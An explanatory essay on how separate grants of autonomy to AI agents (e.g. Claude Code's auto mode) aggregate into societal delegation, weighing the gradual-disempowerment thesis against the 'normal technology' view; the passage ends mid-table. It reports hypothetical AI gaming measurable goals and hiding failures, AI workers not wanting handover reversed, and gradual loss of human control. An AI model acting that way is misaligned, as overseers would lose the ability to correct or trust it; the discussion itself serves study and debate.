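# How many separate grants of autonomy to AI agents add up to a total that nobody decided

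## What it means to delegate to an AI agent, and what the total is

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. A person or organisation grants an agent autonomy by letting it act without approval for each step. People and firms make these grants one at a time and for their own reasons, such as saving an hour or keeping up with a competitor. Together, the grants determine how much of a society's work and decision-making AI agents do, a total that nobody voted on or planned. Some writers see this as a gradual loss of human control, and others see it as an ordinary outcome that people can correct. Still others argue that a few companies and employers do choose the total.

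A programmer might make a single grant of autonomy while working with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. In the Manual setting, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent asks permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. After the thirtieth such prompt of the afternoon, the programmer chooses the option that approves the current command and also switches the session to "auto mode". From then on a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions in the programmer's place and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the request. Another setting, bypassPermissions, removes nearly all of that checking too. Both settings are forms of auto-approve, meaning that the agent acts without asking the user to confirm each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the usual motive as "approval fatigue", in which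 people stop paying attention to what they approve. Early in 2026, newer users ran roughly a fifth of their sessions on full auto-approve and the most experienced users ran over two fifths, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

At that time the programmer had to turn on auto mode. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and later versions start in auto mode on every plan. A programmer who wants to confirm each action now has to choose that setting. An employer's administrator can also turn auto mode off for the whole organisation. So the user, the employer or the vendor can make even this small grant of autonomy.

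### Delegation and its degrees

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a series of decisions that assign tasks, transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, and set roles and limits. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are proposing how delegation should work, so their definition is partly a standard, and the programmer's switch falls short of it. The switch gives the agent authority at once, because the agent may now run commands, but it transfers responsibility less clearly. Nobody can sue or dismiss an AI agent, and the paper warns that without a framework for assigning responsibility, it becomes hard to say who is to blame. Authority can therefore build up with the agents while responsibility stays, at least formally, with people who no longer look at the work.

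Grants also differ in content. The same paper distinguishes an agent that follows a narrow specification from one that may set its own sub-goals. It also covers how often someone monitors the work, how bad a failure would be and whether anyone could undo the result (a sent email is harder to take back than a draft). A grant can include limits. In an example from Anthropic, the instructions for an agent that handles expenses might require it to flag any sum over a hundred dollars, or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. An agent with enough latitude can also pass tasks on to other agents. One human decision then leads to further delegations that no person makes, so a count of human decisions would understate the work handed over.

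*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a scale for how much freedom a grant gives an agent. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, has since adopted it. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they grade it in five levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate the differences by applying every level to the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

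| Level | User's role | What the user still does | The research request at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs everything; the agent helps on demand | The user finds and reads the reports; the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | The agent reads the reports; the user forms hypotheses and analyses the data |
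| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may have no way to take over directly | The agent plans and does the research, and asks which parts of the literature to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions | The agent picks the data and a report format, and asks for a yes |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | The agent delivers a finished report |

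An agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which has high autonomy because it runs all day in the background, unsupervised. A far more capable agent that checks with its user at every turn has less autonomy. The total could therefore rise without any better AI, if people gave more autonomy to the agents they already have.

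Real products don't fit these levels neatly. In Manual mode, Claude Code does much of the planning, which is more than a level 1 agent does, yet it changes little without approval. Auto mode comes closest to level 4, and bypassPermissions approaches level 5, except that the user can still interrupt and redirect the agent. The levels also describe how a developer designed the agent, and users may not act as the design assumes. An approver who approves everything is in practice an observer. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an open problem. It may be common, since users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts by Anthropic's count, though many of those commands were presumably harmless.

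### The total and its two sides

Aggregate delegation, or the total, is how much action and decision-making AI agents receive across society from all grants of autonomy combined. One side of it is dependence, which is how badly people and institutions would do if they lost the AI agents they use. The other is AI independence, which is how much AI agents do without a person approving, watching or being able to stop them.

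AI independence and people's dependence on AI are separate quantities, and one can be high while the other is low. In a hospital where an AI agent drafts every discharge letter and a doctor reads and signs each one, AI independence is low because no letter leaves the building without a signature. But if the hospital had long since let go of the staff who used to prepare the letters and the vendor withdrew the system, patients would be waiting for beds within a day. A hobbyist's agent that sorts photographs all night on a spare computer that nobody checks is at the top of the independence scale, yet the hobbyist might not notice for a week if it stopped.

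Some evidence suggests that the pattern occurs in practice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for these systems, lists over-reliance as a risk even with agents of low autonomy. Anthropic scored nearly a million actions that agents took through its programming interface, rating both autonomy and the harm an error could do from 1 to 10. Retrieving patients' medical records scored higher for risk than automated checks on whether computer systems were running (4.4 against 1.1), but lower for autonomy (3.2 against 8.0). An AI model assigned the scores, and the harm an error could do is only a stand-in for dependence, which concerns what happens when the agent is gone.

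The distinction between AI agents' independence and people's dependence on them matters for any remedy. Requiring a person to approve each action makes the agents less independent but doesn't reduce dependence on them. Keeping trained staff in reserve reduces that dependence without changing how independently the agents act. Anyone who claims that society has delegated "too much" should say whether independence or dependence is too high.

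### How separate grants combine

In the simplest case, the total is the sum of the separate grants. If ten thousand offices each hand over an hour of scheduling a day, the total is ten thousand hours a day, and no office's grant changes what another's does. Even a simple sum can surprise the people who produced it, a point the economist Alfred Kahn made in 1966 using the example of a railway.

In the 1950s a passenger railway line served Ithaca, New York. It was slow and uncomfortable, but it ran in all weather and was the only reliable way into town. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), many travellers went by car, bus or air when conditions allowed, and the line did not earn enough to continue. The railway closed it in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay. Kahn (1966), in *The tyranny of small decisions*, traced the problem to the size of the choices on offer. Each traveller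 could decide only how to make that day's trip, and was never asked whether Ithaca should have a train for days when the roads were bad. Kahn wrote that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market turns this into a large decision X, it does not follow that they "would have voted for that outcome".

The programmer who switches to auto mode is in the traveller's position. They are choosing how often to be interrupted over the next few hours, without considering whether most of the world's software should be written without a person reading each step. But Kahn showed only that free choices can add up to a result the choosers would reject, not that they would reject this one, and plenty of people might vote for fewer interruptions. The railway company in Ithaca also made a large decision, after adding up what its customers had been doing. Anthropic's change of default was similar. The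 company cited its users' habit of approving nearly everything, among other evidence, and then made one decision for all new sessions that had no other setting.

Grants of autonomy combine differently when many of the agents run on the same AI model. Suppose a thousand firms each use an agent that fails, on average, one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, about one firm's agent fails each day on average, and the chance that ten or more fail on a given day is roughly one in ten million. If all the agents run on one model and fail only when it does, every firm's agent fails at once, on average one day in a thousand. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second no firm is unaffected and able to help the others. Tomašev and colleagues argue more generally that too little diversity among the agents people delegate to makes failures correlate and may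 let disruptions cascade. No single firm can detect this from its own records, because its risk is one day in a thousand either way.

The last way grants combine is that one person's grant can bring the total to the threshold at which another person makes one too. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that many people act only once enough others have. At a party, one person will start dancing alone, another will join when one is on the floor, a few more will join when there are three or four, and soon most of the room is dancing. What the crowd ends up doing depends on how these thresholds are distributed among its members. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies this logic to AI.

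The total can depend on very small differences between firms, as in this example in the style of the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who extended the model. Ten accounting firms compete in a town. One will hand its bookkeeping to an AI agent whatever the others do, the next will follow once one firm has done so, the next once two have, and so on up to the firm that waits for nine. All ten delegate. If the second firm is slightly more cautious and waits for two others instead of one, the first firm delegates, nobody follows, and the total stays at one. The firms' attitudes are almost identical in the two cases, so nobody could infer them from the outcome.

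Schelling's dancers join because joining has become comfortable. The holdouts in Hila's model join because refusing has become expensive: once most people accept AI output with little checking, those who still verify it fall behind, and they give up verifying. Hila calls this delegation lock-in and writes the value of delegating, when *n* people already do, as

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*

where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* the effort they cost, and *r* the gain from working the way others work. Past some level of adoption *P* falls, because errors spread and people lose the skill to catch them. The term *rn* keeps growing all the while, so delegating can go on paying for each person as the work of all gets worse (a commons problem, in other words). Hila has no data on how strong either effect is. The paper also allows for a stable mixture in which a minority goes on checking,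 and for institutions that set rules and change what pays.

### Three senses of "unchosen"

The total can be unchosen in three senses: nobody intended it, nobody asked the people concerned about it, or nobody could have changed it alone. All three apply to the Ithaca commuters, but other outcomes are unchosen in only some of these senses. When an election produces a parliament without a majority, perhaps no voter wanted that and no single voter could have prevented it, but everyone had a vote. Anthropic intended its new default and could reverse it alone, but its users had no vote on it, though they can still change their own settings.

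Someone in a cascade may still have had the power to stop it. In the town where all ten accounting firms delegated, the second firm could have done so by waiting for one more competitor to delegate first, but it had no way of knowing this.

Those who think a few companies and employers choose the total believe that someone intended it and that someone could have changed it alone. Those who consider it an ordinary, correctable outcome can accept all three senses in which nobody decided the total, but they dispute that being unable to change it alone matters, because people may still change it together. Those who see a gradual loss of control also accept all three senses, but doubt that acting together will remain possible.

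## The view that the total amounts to a gradual loss of human control

Each time an organisation hands a task to an AI agent, it needs people a little less. Those who regard the total as a loss of human control think this matters more than any mistake the agents make. They argue that governments, markets and cultures treat people tolerably well largely because none of them can run without people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. Its title has become the common name for the outcome, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps.

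This view covers more than grants of autonomy, since it also includes AI companions and songs composed by AI. It concerns how much institutions depend on people, whereas the hospital depended on an agent for its discharge letters. Institutions tend to depend less on people as people come to depend on AI.

### An earlier version of the idea

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a slower catastrophe than the familiar one in which a powerful AI system surprises its makers and seizes control. Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, observed that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can try many ways of persuading a voter to choose Alice and keep whichever works, but it can't find out in the same way whether Alice would help create the society the voter wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful,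 which widens the gap between how well people can pursue measurable goals and how well they can pursue the goals they care about. For example, a police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might at first prevent crime, and later hide its failures and suppress the complaints.

For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Christiano suggested that this work eventually becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand it to the same kind of system. He thought there might never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, partly because people would be getting richer for a time. States that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily.

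Christiano was describing what would follow if researchers failed to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In the comments under the post, he wrote that he expected researchers to succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. He added that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, so "gradual" need not mean generations. Carl Shulman replied that he doubted partial human control would last. He argued that people with fairly well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and undo the harm, while people who had lost the power to undo things would soon lose nearly everything else.

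In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that delegation itself brings the point of no return. Once people have handed their work to a hundred billion AI workers, he said, nearly every actor in the world would be an AI system that does not want the handover reversed.

### The argument in steps

Kulveit and colleagues write that society could drift away from what people want even while each AI system correctly follows its own instructions. A version of their argument, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which makes a case rather than reporting an experiment.

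This view starts from the premise that economies, cultures and states are currently "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce what people want. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need human labour and thought.

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as their example of implicit control. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, because customers have money to spend, and customers have money mainly because they do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues consider implicit control the more important of the two kinds, and hard to appreciate because nobody has ever lived without it.

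Replacing people with AI weakens both their explicit controls, such as strikes and consumer choice, and the implicit control they have because their work is needed. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and shoppers can influence production only while they have money. The explicit controls therefore depend partly on the implicit one, and could remain legally intact after they had stopped being effective.

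Societal systems also reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive. Such harm used to be limited in culture because an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on, a harmful idea no longer needs healthy people to keep it alive. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early case in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. They acknowledge that the harm was slight.

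The paper then argues that the economy, culture and the state influence one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others. If all three drift far enough, people become disempowered, which the paper defines as being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". At the extreme, they could not secure their own survival.

### How one firm's grant puts pressure on the next

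In the town of ten accounting firms, a little extra caution at the second firm was enough to keep the total at one. Kulveit and colleagues, writing about firms in general, name four incentives that would discourage such caution. The accounting firms can illustrate each one.

The most direct pressure is competition. Suppose one firm lets an agent reconcile its clients' accounts and file their tax returns without a partner's approval. The partners work fewer hours, and the firm can lower its fees. A rival whose partners still check every return is now slower and more expensive, even if it uses the same agent. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict oversight itself to put firms at this disadvantage, so competition would increase AI's independence as well as its use.

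Training an accountant takes years, but a firm can copy an agent for the price of the computing power to run it. The first firm can therefore take on clients in the next three towns without hiring anyone. Investors prefer a business that can grow like this, so the cautious firm loses access to capital as well as customers.

Gaps in governance make it more expensive for a firm to keep a human bookkeeper than to use an AI agent, even if both do equally good work for the same basic price. Employing a bookkeeper involves a minimum wage, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax. AI systems had few equivalent restrictions or costs when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025.

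Anticipatory disinvestment requires only the expectation of a capable agent, so it can begin before one exists. If the first firm believes that agents will carry out audits in five years, it stops taking trainees today, and students who believe the same choose another career. A competitor that would rather keep employing people then struggles to find them, so the belief that agents will carry out audits helps to make it true.

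These incentives can work even when every firm judges its own interests correctly. Each firm's grant makes sense given what the others have done, and it changes what makes sense for them. The paper does not estimate how strong the incentives are, though their strength could determine whether two of the ten firms delegate or all of them do.

### From the bookkeepers to the treasury

Suppose all ten firms delegate, and the same happens in most other trades. The government replaces the income tax that the bookkeepers used to pay by taxing the profits of the accounting firms and of the companies that supply the agents. Its budget may look healthier, but the government no longer depends on the earnings of a large number of working citizens, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them.

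Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments live on outside income such as oil revenue. Where governments do not tax their citizens, people take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. The paper also draws on the historical work of Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' need for taxes, labour and soldiers helped make states more responsive to their people.

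The comparison with oil states has limits. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government's source of income does not by itself determine whether it stays democratic. But Norway still needs its citizens as taxpayers, officials, police officers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could reduce all of these needs together, which oil never did. Automated forces would remove a restraint on how badly a government can treat its people, because soldiers recruited from among them may refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising.

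Governments would have their own reasons to grant AI agents autonomy. They compete with other states, AI administration may be cheaper, and AI officials would not take bribes or build rival centres of power.

The outcome could be mild or severe. Under relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than ever, but their share of influence shrinks. They live on investments or government payments, and elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Kulveit and colleagues liken this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states. Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, which puts necessities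 out of reach even though entertainment might be almost free.

The firms' incentives lead most directly to relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment would also require people to lose the property, payments or legal protection that had kept them comfortable. Whether relative disempowerment is bad in itself depends on one's values. Kulveit and colleagues call it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to goals it chose. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might accept it.

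### Why people might notice and still not stop it

One objection is that people would see this happening and act together to stop it, since states regulate markets, voters can dismiss governments, and public opinion influences both. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence also runs the other way, as when companies lobby the governments that regulate them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to influence both policy and public attitudes. A firm that has grown by delegating to AI can likewise spend some of its gains on keeping delegation legal and respectable, while the people it replaced have less to spend on opposing it.

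They also argue that using one system to correct another can shift the burden instead of removing it. Suppose the government taxes AI profits and pays the former bookkeepers an income. The bookkeepers can buy groceries again, but they now depend on a state that doesn't rely on their taxes, so the government has gained economic power over the citizens who are supposed to control it. If voters then ask the state to protect their culture from AI, it gains more say over what they read and watch. Giving voters more power over the state also has a drawback, because government then depends more on opinions that AI systems help to form.

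In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit describes meeting this pattern in conversation. When he raises the loss of wages, people tell him that the state will redistribute wealth. When he raises the state, they point to culture and democratic institutions, and when he raises culture, they suggest an economic or political remedy. He finds each answer reasonable by itself, but argues that each relies on another system that is becoming less dependent on people at the same time.

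The reply shows that a correction can have hidden drawbacks, but not that it must fail. Many governments acted decades late on smoking, but it declined after they taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted tobacco advertising. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they propose ways of measuring how much influence people have lost. But they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They expect limits on AI to delay it at best, because a country that adopted them would give up growth while others did not.

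### What the argument assumes

Some of these steps have support from outside the paper. The history of taxation and the record of oil states give reason to think that governments treat their people better when they depend on them, and the firms' incentives follow from ordinary economics. The largest assumption is that AI will do nearly all human work better and more cheaply than people do. Kulveit and colleagues cite economists who regard this as possible, and then reason about what would follow. If a large share of work still needs people, institutions will still need them too, and the process will stop early.

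The paper also infers from workers losing their wages that people will lose economic power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls very rough notes, Tom Davidson objects that wages are not the only income. If AI does the work, the returns go to the people who own the companies and machines. Competition gives these owners no reason to let AI systems keep the money, because an owner can stay competitive by letting agents run the business without oversight and still collect the profit. If Davidson is right, competition explains why AI systems would become more independent but not why people as a whole would become poor.

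Davidson concludes that the process is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands than to take it from everyone, unless the AI systems fail to serve their owners faithfully. He doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost control if truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals.

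He finds one version more convincing than he expected. In this version, the world has about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs, and people gain an advantage by using agents that are slightly unfaithful to them. They adopt beliefs that excuse this and choose AI systems that play down the danger. A careful minority keeps control of its own wealth, but that is a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

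In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, answered those who trust in ownership with the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the vast new wealth that followed. Owners can evidently lose their position without anyone taking their property. But the aristocrats lost ground to other people, so their decline is weak evidence that everyone could lose ground at once. Kulveit doubts that the owners' advisers would be so reliable. Companies and governments will probably build the most capable systems, and by then weaker AI will already have changed the incentives inside those institutions.

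A reader could also accept the whole mechanism but dispute its starting conditions. Kulveit and colleagues assert that societal systems are fairly aligned today, though they claim only "some degree of alignment" in a footnote, and they test neither claim. If people are already poor at noticing problems and governments are poor at correcting them, society starts from a weaker position and delegation may go faster. Remedies that depend on well-informed voters could then fail from the start.

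Two findings from the United States give this some support. The National Center for Education Statistics reported that the share of adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. After studying 1,779 policy issues from 1981 to 2002, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded in 2014 that majorities generally lose when they disagree with economic elites or organised interests.

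Neither finding measures whether people would notice a loss of control. Gilens and Page's result is also a problem for the original argument, because the American government relied on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials throughout those two decades, yet majorities often failed to get their way. Being needed may protect people's safety and prosperity without giving them much of a say.

Later models that build on the paper differ over where the decline begins. Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* (2026) places the start in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Sahoo's earlier *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes human influence declining in the economy, politics and culture together, while elections continue and representatives approve what algorithms recommend. *Why do we need social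 singularity?* (2026) instead criticises the mechanisms of such gradual scenarios.

### How researchers put the worry in 2026

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with colleagues who use AI before they compete with independent agents. If people working with AI are faster, their work may displace that of their colleagues even where it reflects human values less well. Counting replaced workers would not reveal this change, because the person using AI still has the job.

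In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says that each decision to delegate might make perfect sense, but that thousands or millions of them leave no human really deciding anything. He and a colleague have modelled this mathematically. He considers agenda control the most subtle mechanism, in which people still make the choice but AI has selected the options. People would not miss an option they had never seen, and Boudreaux thinks the change could feel like a relief.

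By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. In it, Kulveit repeated the comparison with oil states and said that people who simply compete with machines will probably lose. Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks what robots can do, ranked gradual disempowerment as his top concern. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, was more concerned about people losing skills they no longer practise. She recommended "strategic friction", meaning set points at which a person has to engage with the work. Claude Code's permission prompts are also friction, and users approve the great majority of them, so the value of Mitchell's proposal would depend heavily on choosing those points well.

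Another work from that month, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), defines the danger more narrowly. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it, and dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to that. People could have little influence at a given time and still have a good chance of regaining it.

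## The view that the total is an ordinary outcome that people can correct

Those who see the total as an ordinary outcome compare it to the number of people who speak English, the layout of London's streets, or the amount of tin the world uses in a year. Countless separate choices produced these outcomes without anyone deciding on them, and people mostly live with them quite well. On this view, the fact that nobody voted on how much work AI agents do isn't a sign that something has gone wrong. If part of the outcome turns out badly, people can change that part, as Londoners did when they built sewers because the filth had become unbearable after centuries of unplanned growth.

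### Decisions made on the spot

Economists have a well-known argument for leaving such choices to the people who face them, which Hayek (1945) made against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He accepted that a panel of experts might collect most scientific knowledge, but thought it could not collect knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle this week. A planner has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, even though those differences may matter for the decision.

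A programmer using Claude Code knows whether today's code is a throwaway script or part of a hospital's payroll, and whether a backup exists. An authority that set one level of autonomy for all programmers would probably be too strict about the script and too lax about the payroll.

People who make decisions locally still need to know something about everyone else, and Hayek thought they could learn it from prices. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive and tens of thousands of people use less of it, though almost none of them know why. Hayek also quoted the philosopher Alfred Whitehead, who held that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. By that standard, a programmer who no longer reads every command may be making progress.

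Hayek said only that nobody had designed an alternative that kept certain valuable features of the price system, such as people's freedom to choose their work and use their own knowledge. He complained that critics misrepresented him as claiming that whatever evolves is best. His argument also depends on prices that carry the relevant information. Ithaca's travellers paid for each trip, but ticket prices did not reflect the line's value as a backup in bad weather. Grants of autonomy can have the same problem. A firm that buys an agent pays no more when a thousand other firms already rely on the same model, even though its choice leaves one fewer firm to help when that model fails.

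Delegation can also make decisions less dispersed. If ten thousand offices hand their scheduling to agents built on one model, someone in each office uses local knowledge in deciding to delegate, but the same model then influences every schedule. How much this matters depends on whether the agents can learn what the office staff know, much of which nobody has written down.

### AI as a normal technology

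Unwritten knowledge is one reason Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly. In their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), "normal" means comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly while leaving people in charge. They expect AI to keep improving, but argue that inventing methods, building products and adopting those products each have their own speed limits.

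Their evidence is strongest for decisions with serious consequences. They compiled about fifty uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. Organisations have good reason to be cautious. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already identified.

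In less dangerous work, adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The gains were largely missing from productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey that found 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

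If adoption were slow, the third of the town's ten accounting firms could watch the first for several years and see which tax returns its agent got wrong, and the profession could write rules before the tenth firm had to choose. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm can copy an agent for the price of computing power, but the firm would still need time to reorganise its office.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. The essay's evidence is mainly about adoption, and Claude Code shows one way delegation could grow faster than adoption. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, no firm had to redesign anything, because people already had the tool. The obstacles to adopting an agent do little to stop people from giving more autonomy to one they already use, although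 users often let agents do less than they could.

### Why firms might keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason people stay in control, because a poorly controlled agent makes too many errors to be good business. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they think that in most settings the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them, or a less careful rival would win. Kulveit and colleagues say something similar.

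People who hold this view see many forms of control between approving everything and approving nothing. For example, a partner at an accounting firm could audit a sample of tax returns every month and give the agent access only to the files it needs. The agent could stop automatically whenever a refund exceeded a set sum, and hold every return for a day so that someone could withdraw it. It would act without approval, but people could still watch and stop it, so counting approvals would overstate its independence.

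Narayanan and Kapoor predict that this kind of work will make up a growing share of human jobs, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to monitoring machines. They also argue that automating a task makes its product cheap, so people turn to tasks that machines don't yet do, including some that don't exist today. If they are right, institutions will still need people, and the argument for a gradual loss of control fails because its largest assumption is false.

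Self-driving cars are their main example of the market rewarding caution. Waymo, which deployed its cars conservatively, had the best safety record and did well commercially. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose self-driving unit was notoriously lax, had to sell it. The example covers only three companies, and Cruise's result depended on regulators revoking its licence.

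Unreliable agents give firms a similar reason for caution. Narayanan and Kapoor have since co-written a paper that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). An agent that prepares 98 of 100 returns correctly is still hard to trust if nobody can predict which two it will get wrong.

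But errors limit delegation only while agents keep making them, and a firm whose agent almost never fails has little commercial reason to keep paying people to watch it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on agents making errors.

A firm also has more reason to prevent losses to itself than losses to others. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and describe how American garment makers, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mining companies once neglected safety to compete, until regulation made them bear the costs. They think social media has gone worse. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the product failed, but researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to society, and regulators have been slow to act. A wrong tax return is like a car crash because the client knows which firm filed it. If a government gradually stops listening to people whose taxes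 it no longer needs, the cause will be much harder to establish. The case for correction is therefore weaker for this kind of harm, which most worries the other side, than it is for accidents.

### Later revisions

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main claim in later writing. In a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they stress that many limits on AI's power lie, and should lie, outside AI systems, so that a system can't overcome them by improving its own design. They add that parts of their framework may eventually need revising.

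In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson published *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to him. According to the paper, Thompson agrees that AI has been slow to affect jobs, since American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary regulation. The paper acknowledges that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. It recommends resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, for example through better-defended hospitals and power grids.

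Resilience requires ordinary policymaking, and Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' record on it "underwhelming". They blame this partly on how many people in American government can block action. This admission weakens their view more than the one about attackers does, because the view relies on ordinary institutions to correct the total.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have also acknowledged that agents can do more without help. In a newsletter post the same month, they and three colleagues criticised Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google released neither it nor the code. Even so, the five wrote that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. As agents get stuck less often, firms have one less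 reason to hold back from giving them autonomy.

Even if AI is a normal technology, the total autonomy people grant it could be very large. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, describes an interview in which Narayanan seemed to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI systems. If that account is accurate, he may disagree with Kulveit and colleagues more about whether people will still be in charge afterwards than about how much they will delegate.

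### How society pushes back

Institutions often adapt because people force them to. *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 paper by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises gradual scenarios for leaving this out. It examines Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until it collapses. Jedlička says every feedback loop in both scenarios makes the danger worse. He also cites a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama that explicitly assumes limited resources are the only outside disruption to AI progress.

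In the accounting town, the first firm's lower fees put pressure on the second to delegate. But dismissed bookkeepers might complain to the local newspaper, and sympathetic clients might move to a rival that promised a human accountant. That rival would then profit from not delegating.

Jedlička proposes five kinds of social mechanism that could redirect a gradual process. When applied to delegation, each could slow it down or speed it up.

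| Mechanism | How it could slow delegation | How it could speed delegation up |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation and performativity: people act on what they believe about AI, and a shared belief can bring about what it predicts | Voters blame AI for job losses, whatever the real cause, and demand limits | Students expect agents to do audits and avoid accountancy, so firms run short of people |
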